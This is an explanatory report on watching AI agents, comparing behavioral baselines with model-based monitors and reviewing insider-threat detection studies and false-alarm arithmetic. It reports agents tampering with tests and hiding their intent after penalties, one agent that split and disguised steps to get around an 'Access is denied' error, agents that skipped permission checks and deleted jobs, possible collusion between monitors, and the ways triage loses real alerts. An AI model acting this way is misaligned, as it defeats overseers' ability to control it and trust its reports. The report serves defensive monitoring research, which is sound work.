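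Even an accurate label can be too broad. Bai and colleagues compared token use with experts' estimates of how long each problem would take a programmer. About 7 percent of the problems rated at under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average problem rated at over an hour. The ratings weren't designed for anomaly detection, but the comparison shows that categories that seem sensible to people may not group similar runs together.

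A new task has no history. After ten runs, an estimate of its standard deviation is typically off by about a quarter, assuming the counts roughly follow a bell curve. Reducing the error to a tenth takes about 50 runs, which rare tasks accumulate slowly. Setting a baseline for a general assistant is harder still, because someone may ask it to plan a conference in the morning and compare insurance contracts after lunch. Grouping both requests in a category called "research" would restore much of the variance that separate baselines were supposed to remove.

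### Changes that reset what is normal

A baseline that fits an agent today may not fit it next week, because legitimate changes in its normal behavior, called drift, can be sudden. *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026) attributes the path an agent takes to the combination of its task, model, prompt, effort setting, surrounding software and working environment. A change in any of these can alter the path.

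Changing only the model can greatly change how many steps an agent takes. On Mehta's programming problems, GPT-5 averaged 10.5 steps and Gemini 3 Pro averaged 81.8. GPT-5's standard deviation was about 30 percent of its mean, so an average Gemini run would have a z-score of about 22 against GPT-5's baseline. A company that switched from GPT-5 to Gemini and kept the old baseline could expect nearly every run to trigger an alert.

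An agent's behavior also depends on the code it works on. Trivedi and Schmitt gave the same agent two versions of each program that behaved identically but differed in how tidy the code was. With the tidier version, the agent reopened files it had already edited about a third less often. Tidying the code could therefore shift an agent's baseline even if the agent itself stayed the same.

In *Behavioral testing for AI agents* (2026), the software company Red Hat gives the example of an agent that starts searching the web whenever someone types "Hello", after an update that passed every conventional test. Red Hat recommends running standard requests repeatedly, eight times by default, and checking how often the agent chooses the right tools. Developers need to review which tools they expect the agent to choose whenever they change the prompt, model or tools. Red Hat warns that if an agent gets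 new tools every week, the standard requests go out of date faster than they add value.

The change records that Sharif's proposal requires would help explain such shifts. Hirschberg would also check whether the agent's other behavior stays the same and its use of computing resources stays within the usual range. In one of his examples, an agent takes on a new access role two hours after developers revise its prompt. He would investigate despite the timing, because a prompt revision doesn't normally require new access.

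An agent's behavior can shift because of changes outside the company. The service that hosts its model can change the model version or send requests to different machines at any time, leaving the customer with no record to explain the shift. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) fixed the agent software and model names in their experiments but could not fix the model versions that the hosting services supplied.

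A rolling baseline adapts to drift, but it also adapts to slow misuse, as with the support agent that sent 3 percent more emails each day. If an attacker makes the agent that reads 4,000 files a day, with a standard deviation of 150, read 20 more files each day than the day before, it reads about 6,000 a day after 100 days. That count has a z-score of 13 against the original baseline but only about 1.4 against the previous 30 days, because the average has risen to 5,690 and the steady increase has widened the standard deviation to 229.

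Once a steady increase fills the 30-day window, its average z-score cannot exceed about 1.8, however steep it is, because a steeper rise also increases the standard deviation. The attacker is most likely to be caught in the first few weeks, when the window still contains mostly ordinary days. Comparing the window with an older baseline could reveal the rise, but it would also keep raising alerts about a business that had simply gained customers.

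### An agent and a script that behave alike

Canale and Soulis studied how to distinguish agents from ordinary software on Windows laptops in order to address shadow AI, meaning AI tools that employees use without approval. They describe a limit that applies even to a perfectly stable baseline: behavior alone cannot distinguish "behavioral twins", two programs that start the same kinds of processes and make the same pattern of connections but differ in the identity of the software or of the service they contact. If a detector's score f depends only on behavior β, then β(a) = β(b) implies f(a) = f(b), so the detector must flag both programs or neither.

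Canale and Soulis tested this with 12 synthetic agents that contacted AI services and ran harmless commands. They made twins of three agents by pointing the same scripts at ordinary services, such as a public catalog of Python software. They also ran six other harmless workloads. One behavioral rule flagged any program that had an encrypted web connection and had started a command shell, and a second applied the same test only to certain types of program. The first rule detected 10 of the 12 agents and the second detected 9, but both also flagged all three twins and a routine software installation.

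Canale and Soulis's own detector combines behavior with identity, for example by checking whether a connection leads to a known AI provider. It flagged none of the nine harmless workloads and detected each agent in most of five repetitions. The test favored the detector because its developers had corrected it after seeing some of the test cases and scanned each agent within seconds of its start. It missed an agent that reached its model through an unknown intermediary. In a separate test, it reported an intermittent agent in only 15 of 40 randomly timed scans.

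The same reasoning applies to an approved agent that misbehaves. As with an employee's planned migration, a legitimate export may differ from theft only in who requested it and whether that person had the authority to do so.

Canale and Soulis's result counts most heavily against detectors that rely only on the amount, timing and order of activity. They count host names as identity, so by their definition a rule that flags the first connection to an unfamiliar server uses more than behavior. They also accept that richer behavioral evidence, such as the delay between a model's response and the next command, might separate real agents from real scripts.

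### Why narrow agents are easier

Defenders of baselines can reply that companies mostly deploy agents far more limited than a general assistant. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed developers of 86 agent systems in production or pilot use and found that 68 percent of the systems took at most ten steps before a person intervened. It also found that teams deliberately gave up some capability to keep their agents controllable. An agent limited to ten steps and a small set of tools has few ways to vary. Yagubyan's results support this, since average similarity between tool sequences was 0.89 on clearly specified tasks and 0.79 on vague ones such as "Get me ready for the investor call."

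The survey ran from July to October 2025 and drew heavily on the researchers' professional networks, so the share of such limited agents may be different now. The ten steps an agent takes before a person intervenes can also be one stage of a much longer job. Still, the reply is convincing for an agent that processes invoices or sorts patients, particularly if a scheduler supplies the task label and developers record every change.

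An agent with a narrow job is the easiest to control without a baseline. If it needs only six tools and two databases, the company can block everything else. Anomaly scoring would still help detect unusual numbers or combinations of permitted actions. It would help more with a programming agent that can run almost any command on a developer's laptop, but that agent's normal behavior is much harder to describe.

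## The case for monitoring agents with another model

An anomaly score measures how rare an agent's action is. Another approach is to use a model-based monitor, a language model that reads the agent's trace and judges whether the action fits the agent's task and the rules it works under. A manager does roughly the same when reviewing someone's work.

Suppose a clerk asks the invoice agent to reconcile May's invoices, and the agent sends the whole payments database to an outside address. The monitor can detect that nothing in the request calls for this, without any record of what the agent did in April. If the finance director had asked the agent to send the database to the company's auditors, the same export would be part of the task, but an anomaly score alone couldn't distinguish it from the first.

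This approach avoids several of the problems with baselines. A monitor can assess an agent on its first run, even if the agent will exist for only an hour. It can also take the task into account, so it needn't flag 200 tool calls during a long review just because most of the agent's tasks take five.

The monitor needs information about what the task allows. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) advises outside organizations that test its models' hacking skills to give their monitors the scope of each exercise, including the targets, the permitted actions and the limits on network access. A security test may require the agent to try to break into a server, and a monitor without the scope could not reliably distinguish permitted targets from other servers.

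Companies usually also tell the monitor what kinds of misbehavior to look for. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi quotes Anthropic's list, which includes deceiving the user, sabotaging the task, weakening security and making an agent's activity harder to observe. He would add anything the monitor can't explain. That would restore part of anomaly detection, since behavior could trigger an alert just for being strange.

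### Why the monitor has to be trustworthy

A monitor that helped a misbehaving agent avoid detection could be worse than no monitor, because people would rely on its reports. Trusted monitoring uses a model judged unlikely to work against its overseers, often one weaker than the agent, to score the agent's behavior, and people review what it flags. A weaker model can be easier to trust because it is less able to keep up a deception, and people may have used it long enough to notice warning signs.

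Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a similar arrangement. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) describes Claude Opus 4.6 monitoring agents that included the much more capable Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had seen no sign that Opus 4.6 had harmful goals, and believed it could not reliably hide such goals across heavy use.

Anthropic also looked for collusion, in which one Claude model covers for another. Its researchers spent tens of hours reading traces that Claude models had scored, some chosen at random, and found no signs of deliberate tampering with the scores. They also put models in the role of monitor and gave them opportunities to overlook misbehavior by another copy of the same model. None did anything concerning. However, Anthropic ran few of these tests, and the scenarios were probably not very realistic. Opus 4.6 also did most of the grading, so the evidence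 that Claude models make honest monitors depends partly on a Claude model's judgment.

A weaker monitor may also fail to understand what a stronger agent is doing. It helps if the monitor can read the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts or answers. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes an experiment in which an agent had to complete unfinished programs so that they passed tests, and sometimes cheated by tampering with the tests. OpenAI used an older model, GPT-4o, to monitor the agent, and compared a monitor that saw only the agent's actions with one that also saw its reasoning.

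The monitor that could read the agent's reasoning caught far more cheating than the one that couldn't, because the agent often wrote down its plan in plain phrases such as "Let's hack". A weak monitor can flag that sentence even if it would miss the same trick in 10,000 lines of code. The advantage may not last, since an agent that OpenAI penalized for such thoughts during training learned to hide its intent and kept cheating.

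### OpenAI's monitor for its own coding agents

OpenAI has begun monitoring the coding agents its employees use, which can reach some of the company's internal systems, including the code behind its safeguards. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), the monitor receives the whole conversation, including the employee's messages, the agent's chain of thought, its tool calls and the tools' output. Within 30 minutes of the end of a session, it categorizes any suspicious behavior, rates its severity and alerts the staff who investigate.

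When OpenAI described the system in March 2026, the monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI's strongest model at the time. This isn't trusted monitoring in the strict sense, because OpenAI had no separate grounds for trusting the monitor more than the agents it checked. One reader objected that if the latest model started scheming, it might deliberately fail to report models like itself.

An OpenAI researcher who works on the system agreed that the company had to watch for collusion and measure it, but still thought the most powerful models were the best choice for now. This was partly because the main problem OpenAI saw was agents obsessed with completing a task, or with seeming to complete it. OpenAI also checks each run several times with different monitors, including older models.

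The reply is reasonable but incomplete. An agent that cuts corners to finish its own task has no obvious reason to protect another agent, but a monitor with the same flaw might give a plausible verdict without reading the trace carefully. OpenAI also learned what its agents do wrong partly from this monitor, so if the monitor were hiding something, the evidence for the reply would be unreliable too. The older monitors are a better answer to the objection because a newer model would have to fool them as well.

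The system covered about 99.9 percent of the coding agents' traffic, and most of the rest came from custom or local setups. In five months it monitored tens of millions of runs. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, or about seven a day, which is few enough for people to investigate. Many of these alerts occurred because OpenAI was deliberately testing the agents. No real conversation reached the highest severity level, which is for rare and serious behavior such as coherent scheming. The system also flagged every case that employees had reported and found others that they had not.

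In one case, an agent received the error "Access is denied" and tried several ways around the restriction. It disguised suspicious content and split the work into steps that each looked harmless, before switching to a permitted method. OpenAI found that its own instructions had encouraged this and rewrote them, which made such incidents less common but did not end them. A monitor that reads the whole trace can connect these steps to the earlier error, which would be difficult for software that scores each step separately.

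### Why these figures do not give recall

OpenAI's figures show that the monitor finds real problems, but not what share of them it finds. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 alerts were genuine. Those same alerts would mean a recall of 80 percent if agents misbehaved 500 times in those five months, but only 10 percent if they misbehaved 4,000 times.

*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a paper from the AI governance research organization GovAI, points out that the match with employees' reports means little if employees notice only obvious misbehavior. Suppose 100 of the 4,000 cases were obvious and the rest were subtle. A monitor that caught all the obvious cases and 300 of the subtle ones would match every report from employees while missing 90 percent of the misbehavior.

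OpenAI acknowledges it cannot yet confidently measure how much the monitor misses in real use. The monitor scored perfectly on a test in which an agent tries to sabotage code changes, but OpenAI says this test is easier than real deployment in several ways.

To estimate recall, a company needs traces that it already knows to be bad. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used cases of cheating that people had found by hand to test a monitor that looks for cheating in its evaluations. It still treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds. OpenAI and Anthropic also use synthetic attacks, which are traces written to contain the kind of harm a misaligned agent might do. The resulting recall estimate is informative only if these attacks resemble real ones.

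In results Anthropic published in April, one of its monitors flagged 97 percent of attempts in SHADE-Arena, a test in which an agent pursues a hidden goal while doing its assigned task. It also flagged about 1 percent of Anthropic's ordinary internal traffic. On a harder set of traces, it flagged 87 percent, but only 63 percent when 200,000 tokens of harmless activity came before the misbehavior. The drop matters because agents increasingly do work that takes hours or days and leaves long traces.

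### Cases lost between the monitor and the reviewer

One percent of a large company's traffic is too much for people to read, so Anthropic adds a second stage of automated triage to decide which alerts a person should see. That stage discards 95 percent of what this monitor flags, and researchers read about 50 runs a week from the whole system.

Triage can discard real misbehavior along with false alarms. Anthropic hid five traces from an internal exercise in a day's traffic, and the second stage forwarded four of them. If that rate and the 97 percent from SHADE-Arena both held for real attacks, about 78 percent would reach a researcher, though five traces are far too few to rely on. In two real incidents, Mythos Preview accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs. The monitor flagged both, but neither reached a researcher through the system, probably because the second stage concentrated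 on more serious risks.

The loss was larger in some of the August results, where thezvi reports that the second stage cut false positives by a factor of about 185 but in two cases lost most of the true positives. He is less worried if the losses are random, because an agent that misbehaves repeatedly would still be caught eventually. If they follow a pattern, the same kind of misbehavior could get through every time. GovAI wants companies to publish the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review and the share that reviewers then escalate, since a high score for the monitor alone can hide these losses.

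Some activity never reaches the monitor. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), one Anthropic monitor samples 25 percent of the steps in which the most common coding agents make a tool call that might have a significant effect, and 0.2 percent of other internal traffic that shows signs of tool use.

The first rate is better than it sounds, because each step the monitor reads comes with the earlier part of the run. Suppose an agent does something harmful and then takes nine more steps, each with the same independent chance of selection. The chance that the monitor sees the harmful action at least once is:

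1 − (1 − 0.25)¹⁰ ≈ 94 percent

At a sampling rate of 0.2 percent, the same calculation gives about 2 percent.

In one incident outside this coverage, an Anthropic employee whose AI use was neither logged nor monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started other agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. People found out because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

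### Checking an agent against its own instructions

A monitor with a short list of concerns has to rely heavily on its own judgment. A company can instead give it the specific rules the agent was supposed to follow, which are often already written in the agent's instructions. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) introduces AgentPex, a tool that does this automatically.

AgentPex first uses a language model to extract every explicit, checkable rule from the agent's instructions. For an agent that handles airline bookings, it found 68 rules about what the agent writes and 36 about the order of its actions. It then predicts from the customer's request which tool calls the task needs. Finally, a model compares the trace with the rules and the predicted plan, and scores each aspect from 0 to 100. The overall score cannot exceed the lowest score on the most critical checks, so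 good formatting can't make up for a serious failure.

Sharma and colleagues tested AgentPex on 424 traces from simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a phone company. In one trace, a customer with seven flight reservations asked the agent to cancel two duplicates. The agent canceled the right ones and received full marks on the original test, which scored only the result. AgentPex flagged the run because the agent never checked that the cancellations had gone through.

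Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke at least one rule in 48 of its 58 runs with a perfect result. Its most frequent violation was writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message, which it did in 128 of its 140 runs. A baseline built from those 140 runs would have treated this violation as normal and the 12 runs that obeyed the rule as unusual. Most of these violations did little harm, but another model, o4-mini, changed a customer's account without the required identity check in seven instances.

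People who reviewed 13 of AgentPex's flags found no false positives. That is encouraging, though the sample was small and came only from the phone company's traces. AgentPex was much worse at detecting failed tasks. At one threshold, its check of what the agent wrote flagged 48 percent of the runs that failed the original test. Some failures involved wrong database entries, which the conversation didn't reliably reveal. A failed task isn't necessarily misconduct, so this figure doesn't measure recall for harmful behavior.

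AgentPex also depends on what the company thought to write down. If the instructions never forbid sending the customer list to a stranger, AgentPex has no such rule to extract, but a monitor with a general brief would probably flag the action anyway. The general monitor can still miss a fault if it doesn't recognize the behavior as wrong. AgentPex also flags many trivial violations. Sharma and colleagues warn that developers will stop paying attention if style violations appear alongside serious security violations, and recommend ranking violations by severity and merging duplicates.

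### Cost, delay and privacy

Checking one trace with AgentPex took about nine calls to a small model, GPT-5 mini, and cost 1.9 cents. At that rate, checking the 4,000 runs that the 200 copies of the invoice agent produce each day would cost about $76. If each run cost a dollar, the checks would add about 2 percent, far less than the doubling that Exabeam's Wilson thought possible. But the traces in the AgentPex test were customer-service conversations, and a stronger monitor reading a long programming run would cost much more.

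Companies can save money by using simpler software to select what the monitor reads. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search through about 481 million stored traces for cases in which Claude had reached the internet when it shouldn't have. Software first flagged 9.2 million traces, about 2 percent, that had signs such as public web addresses, and Claude then reviewed those. At AgentPex's price, reviewing all 481 million would have cost about $9 million instead of $175,000. The risk is that the monitor can't catch anything the first filter discards.

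Delay is a more serious limitation. OpenAI's monitor reports up to 30 minutes after a session ends, and by then an agent could have sent a database outside the company. Late detection is still useful when the company can undo the damage, such as a change to its code, but it can't undo a data leak.

To prevent the harm, the monitor has to judge each action before it happens. In August 2026, Anthropic introduced a classifier that detects attempts to escape its test environments. When it flags one, it blocks the tool call, ends the task and alerts a person. Checking every action first can slow down ordinary work. If each check took three seconds, the invoice agent's 33 tool calls would take an extra 99 seconds. AgentPex took 139 seconds per trace, which is acceptable for a review afterwards but far too slow before every action.

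A monitor also needs more private information than a baseline. Software can count the files an agent opened without reading them, but a monitor may need to see their contents, the employee's requests and the agent's reasoning. OpenAI limits the intrusion by showing people only the conversations that the monitor flags as problematic. The monitor still reads the rest, and somebody has to protect those records.

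The conflict is sharper when the traffic belongs to customers. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic is moving toward keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, even though some customers have chosen to have nothing stored. Anthropic's reason is that an attack may consist of many requests that each look harmless. It says it had to look across many requests over time to catch several attacks in which someone used a customer's stolen account or access key against that customer. A monitor that reads one run at a time would miss such a pattern, because finding it requires the kind of long history that behavior analytics relies on.

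### The two methods compared

| | Anomaly scoring | Model-based monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| What it compares | An agent's activity with its own past or with a peer group | An agent's trace with its task and the rules |
| What data it needs | Logs tied to a stable identity, and enough history of similar work to form a baseline | The request, the tool calls and their results, the limits of the task and, ideally, the agent's chain of thought; no history |
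| What it can find without being told | Any change in the features it measures, even if nobody foresaw the cause | Actions that a capable reader would recognize as wrong, even if they are common or the agent is new |
| What it misses | Misbehavior that stays within the baseline, was there from the start or grows slowly enough to become part of it | Misbehavior that looks legitimate in the trace, is spread over many runs, falls outside the sample or goes unreported by an untrustworthy monitor |

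## How well anomaly scoring finds employee insiders

The argument for extending behavior analytics to agents depends on the method working on employees. Companies rarely publish staff activity logs, so most researchers have tested detectors on simulated companies, where the detectors score well. A few have tested them inside real companies, with volunteers or scripted characters playing the insiders. There, the detectors found far fewer insiders when the workload was kept to what reviewers could manage.

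### The CERT dataset

The most widely used simulation is the CERT insider threat dataset. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute and the company ExactData released it in 2013, with funding from the US defense research agency DARPA. Glasser and Lindauer, who made the dataset, explain in *Bridging the Gap* that suitable real data was very hard to obtain.

The dataset covers about 500 days of invented logins, emails, web visits, file transfers and use of removable drives. A few of the invented employees are scripted to commit crimes. One starts logging in after hours, copies data to a removable drive and uploads it to WikiLeaks before leaving the company. Another, a system administrator, steals a supervisor's password and uses it to send an alarming mass email.

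*The Cert Dataset Decade* (Jurišić and Tomičić, 2026) reviewed 131 studies that used the CERT dataset. Nearly half relied on version 4.2, which has 70 insiders among 1,000 users. Fewer than a quarter used the more realistic version 6.2, which has 5 among 4,000. A detector that wrongly flagged 1 percent of innocent users would raise about 9 false alarms in version 4.2 and about 40 in version 6.2, which has far fewer insiders to find. Jurišić and Tomičić call the result a "performance bubble". The problem persisted in September 2026, when *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework Combining Multi-Agent Simulation* (Kausar, Muallem and colleagues, 2026) still used 252 users from version 4.2 as its outside benchmark.

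Innocent behavior in the CERT dataset is also too orderly. Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Facade*, a paper on Google's own detection system, that the CERT simulation draws normal activity at random from fixed probabilities. Real employees are much less predictable. They cover for sick colleagues, change teams and open the wrong folder, and each can trigger a false alarm that a simulation would not produce.

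Many of the detectors also learn from labeled examples of the same few scripts they must later find. This tests whether a detector can recognize a known crime, but a company also needs to catch an insider who does something new. Jurišić and Tomičić add that researchers rarely report how long detection takes or how many alerts an analyst must read to find one insider.

### Scripted thefts in a real company's records

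DARPA also funded a test with real employees, which Senator, Goldberg and colleagues reported in 2013 in *Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity*. The unnamed company had about 5,500 people. Software on their computers recorded logins, file access, emails, instant messages, printing and web visits. Each person generated about 1,000 records a day, for a total of about 5.5 million a day. The researchers turned these records into more than 100 measures, such as the share of a person's file activity that involved removable drives.

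An independent team wrote insider cases based on real crimes and added the fictional activity to the records of employees whose normal work fit the case. *Simulating Malicious Insiders in Real Host-Monitored User Data*, by Wallnau, Lindauer and colleagues, describes preparing such test data as episodes of a fictional crime series. In the main case that Senator and colleagues had to detect, three employees conspire by email and instant message to steal intellectual property and start their own company. The researchers received the answers only after submitting their rankings.

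The detectors usually scored user-days, meaning one person's activity on one day. Six people accounted for the 44 malicious user-days in October 2012. One of the best general detectors, which compared each day with the same person's other days, had an AUC of 0.979. AUC is the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen malicious day above a randomly chosen innocent one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance.

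Over 22 working days, 5,500 people produce about 121,000 user-days. Even with an AUC of 0.979, a malicious day ranks below about 2,500 innocent ones on average. Only 2 of the 44 malicious days were in the detector's top 100, and 11 were in the top 1,000. The top 5,000 contained 37 of them, but analysts would have to review more than 200 user-days every working day to cover that many.

Another detector looked for small groups stealing files under a leader. Its AUC in September was only 0.806, partly because it ignored 33 of that month's 98 malicious days that didn't fit its assumptions. But it ranked 9 malicious days in its top 50 and 43 in its top 500, which made it far more useful for a team that can read only a few cases. Its success came from knowledge of how such thefts work as well as from anomaly scoring.

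Ranking employees by a whole month of activity was more manageable. One method ranked all six October insiders between 30th and 228th out of roughly 5,500 employees. An analyst who found one conspirator might also have traced the others through their messages.

The results depend heavily on which crimes the independent team chose to script. A detector based on web activity did slightly worse than guesswork in September because the scripted insiders rarely used the web. Senator and colleagues considered their system not yet ready for deployment. *Detecting Unknown Insider Threat Scenarios*, by Young, Memory and colleagues, reports that a later test on eight months of real activity detected a large variety of cases the system's developers had not anticipated.

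### Google's test with 15 volunteers

Google has used its system, Facade, since 2018 in a workforce of more than 100,000. When someone opens a document, database table or internal website, Facade compares the people who have opened it before with data about this person, mainly who their managers, meeting partners and code reviewers are. This resembles the method that Exabeam's Lin borrowed from film recommendations. Facade gives little weight to volume.

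Facade has no labeled crimes to learn from. Its developers instead train it to distinguish real visits from artificial ones, which they create by pairing one employee's action with another employee's context. Kantchelian and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, a model trained this way ranks events by a quantity called lift:

lift = P(action, context) / (P(action) × P(context))

Suppose chip designers make 1 percent of all visits at a company but 80 percent of visits to the plans for a new chip. The lift for a designer opening the plans is 80 divided by 1, or 80. If accountants make 2 percent of all visits and 0.01 percent of visits to the plans, their lift is 0.005. An accountant's visit to the plans is therefore highly suspicious, while a designer's is not, even if hardly anyone opens them.

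To test Facade, 15 employees spent two weeks looking for sensitive information outside their normal work, such as designs for an unreleased device. They used their own accounts and chose their own methods. Kantchelian and colleagues calculated that reviewers who checked the ten highest-ranked people each day would have caught three or four of the 15.

That is a strong result for so large a workforce. Ten people a day is less than 0.01 percent of the workforce, and simpler ways of combining each person's scores needed far more reviews to do as well. But most of the attackers would have gone undetected, and the calculation assumes that a reviewer always recognizes an attacker. Over two weeks, the reviewers would have examined up to 140 people to find those three or four attackers.

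The test also suited Facade, because the volunteers had instructions to go outside their usual area of work. Kantchelian and colleagues acknowledge that the system cannot detect an employee who misuses files relevant to their own job. It would therefore miss a sales manager who copies the customer list before joining a competitor, one of the standard cases that companies buy behavior analytics to catch.

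In its first weeks, Facade also uncovered several real malicious events that nobody had suspected, though Google doesn't say how many or how serious they were. No public study from 2025 or 2026 appears to test a detector on real employees in comparable detail.

### ChimeraLog

Recent work has focused on better simulations. *Chimera* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) simulates a games developer, a finance company and a medical institution, each with 20 employees played by AI agents. The agents held meetings, wrote emails and planned their own days for a simulated month. Some also carried out attacks, of 15 types in all, alongside their ordinary work. The resulting dataset, ChimeraLog, has about 25 billion log entries.

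Five security experts rated samples for realism from 1 to 5. ChimeraLog averaged 4.20, almost the same as logs from a competition among real students, while CERT averaged 1.78. Many of the CERT emails are meaningless strings of words.

Yu and colleagues then trained and tested four existing detectors on each dataset. The table gives their F1 scores.

| Detector | CERT | Games developer | Finance company | Medical institution |
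|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Convolutional network | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Graph network | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| DS-IID, a deep-learning system | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

The average scores are about 0.93 on CERT and 0.76 on ChimeraLog. The paper's abstract gives 0.99 and 0.83, which don't match its detailed results. Every detector did worse on ChimeraLog, but even these lower scores are probably higher than a real company would get, because about 30 percent of the ChimeraLog test cases were malicious.

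Four detectors trained on CERT failed almost completely on ChimeraLog. Three of them flagged every case as an attack. Each of the three still had an F1 score of 0.46, because flagging every case catches all the attacks, and 30 percent of the cases were attacks.

Language models play all the employees in ChimeraLog, which gives the data some unusual patterns. Agents running on DeepSeek's model worked until 10:47 p.m. on average, about three hours later than those running on OpenAI's, because they got stuck revising documents. A detector trained on this data could learn to treat such habits as normal employee behavior.

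### Few cases and uncertain labels

Even a company with excellent logs has few confirmed insiders to test a detector on. CERT version 6.2 has five insiders, so each one a detector misses lowers its recall by 20 percentage points. Google's test of Facade had 15 attackers, and if Facade caught three of them, the 95 percent confidence interval for its recall runs from about 4 to 48 percent.

Labels are a deeper problem because they depend on which employees the company investigates. Suppose a company has ten insiders and investigates 50 alerts, which expose two of them. The company treats the other eight as innocent in its records. If a new detector flags those eight, its developers will count eight false positives unless someone investigates again. A detector trained on the two confirmed cases would also learn to find the kind of insider the company already catches.

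Senator's team and Kantchelian's team at Google both handled this by assuming that nearly all recorded activity was innocent. Kantchelian's team tested what happens when that assumption is wrong by adding the volunteers' attacks to Facade's training data as normal behavior. With four copies of the attacks, Facade still ranked some of the malicious events among the most suspicious 1 in 100,000. With 256 copies, it did worse than random choice.

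A detector that works in one company may also fail in another. *Rising From the Ashes* (Ciocarlie, Grosse and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to differences in roles, workflows and acceptable behavior. Kausar and colleagues trained a classifier for suspicious emails on messages from the energy company Enron, and it did not transfer to emails about running facilities. Retraining it on facilities emails raised its F1 score to 0.97, although those emails were synthetic and built from templates. But within a single company, Facade detected the staged attacks about as well with a year-old model as with a new one, partly because it receives updated information about each person's colleagues every day.

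The last obstacle is that most unusual behavior is innocent. Ciocarlie and colleagues say that both hand-written rules and learned models still produce far more false positives than analysts can review.

Facade reduces false positives by discarding a suspicious event if several people with similar colleagues did something similar at about the same time. For visits to internal websites, this cut false positives more than 20-fold at the strictest alert thresholds. The filter relies on attackers rarely controlling several accounts, so it might also discard the activity of three conspirators on the same team.

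### What changes when the insider is an agent

Test cases are much easier to obtain for agents than for employees. A company can copy the invoice agent into a test environment, hide malicious instructions in 500 invoices and record what happens. If a detector catches 400 of 500 successful attacks, its recall on that kind of attack is 80 percent, give or take about 3.5 points. The company can repeat the test whenever it changes the agent, without asking employees to spend two weeks simulating theft.

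The labels are also more reliable because the company knows which runs it attacked. ChimeraLog's labels also come from the attack plans. *Chimera* (Yu, Xie and colleagues, 2026), the conference version of the paper, also breaks each attack into stages and lists the evidence that each stage should leave in the logs. Someone still has to check that the attack took place, since an agent may ignore the malicious instructions or fail to carry them out. In the ChimeraLog simulation, agents running on Google's Gemini failed 22.5 percent of simple tasks at the first attempt.

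Staging misbehavior does not label the agent's real work. If an agent misbehaves in a way that nobody thought to stage, the company will learn of it only through an investigation, as with an employee. The detector may also fail on an agent that uses a different model or does a different job. Most of the unusual runs it flags will probably still be harmless.

Some methods that worked for employees have no obvious equivalent for agents. Kantchelian and colleagues say that Facade does not apply to agents, because it describes people by their meetings, code reviews and managers, and how best to describe an agent remains an open question. Facade's filter for shared behavior would also be risky for agents. If one malicious invoice template misled 50 copies of the invoice agent in the same hour, the filter could treat their behavior as harmless because it matched.

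## False alarms at the volume of agent activity

A company can measure a detector's recall and false positive rate by staging attacks, but a detector that does well on both can still produce useless alerts. Harmful runs are rare, and a company with many agents has an enormous number of harmless ones. Flagging just 1 percent of the harmless runs can create so many false alarms that the real cases are hard to find.

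### The base-rate calculation

Bayes' rule gives the share of alerts that are real. If p is the base rate, meaning the share of all activity that is harmful, then:

share of alerts that are real = (p × recall) / (p × recall + (1 − p) × false positive rate)

Suppose a company scores 10,000 employees, 5 of whom are misbehaving, using a detector with 80 percent recall and a 1 percent false positive rate. The detector flags 4 of the 5, along with about 100 innocent employees, so about 4 percent of the alerts are real. Investigating about 104 people to find 4 is tedious but possible.

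Suppose an equally accurate detector scores 1,000,000 agent runs in a day, 10 of which are bad. It flags 8 of the 10 and about 10,000 harmless runs, so only 0.08 percent of the alerts are real. At five minutes per alert, the company would need about 100 people to read them full time. The detector would need a false positive rate of 0.01 percent, with the same recall, to keep false alarms to 100 a day.

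The number of bad runs is a guess, but it hardly affects the workload. If 1,000 runs were bad instead of 10, about 7 percent of the alerts would be real, and reviewers would still have to read roughly 10,000 false alarms.

A false-alarm rate of 0.01 percent is achievable if low recall is acceptable. Facade stayed below that rate in Google's test but would have missed most of the attackers. Judging by the alert counts that IT Brief UK reports, OpenAI's monitor must also have a rate of about 0.01 percent or lower, but its recall is unknown.

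A company can also reduce false alarms by scoring several runs together. If 50,000 copies of the invoice agent each run 20 times a day, they produce a million runs. Scoring each copy once a day, instead of scoring every run, would cut the false alarms from 10,000 to 500, but it would also make a single bad run harder to detect. If a run normally makes 5 tool calls, with a standard deviation of 2, a bad run with 15 calls has a z-score of 5. Over 20 independent runs, the normal total is 100 with a standard deviation of about 9, so the same ten extra calls produce a z-score of only 1.1.

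The problem predates AI agents. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, considered a small office whose computers produced a million log records a day, 20 of them from intrusions. Even if a detector caught all 20, it would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. Axelsson thought this might be unattainable. He also expected the problem to get worse, because faster computers would produce more records without a matching increase in intrusions. Agents are likely to have the same effect, since they generate far more events than people.

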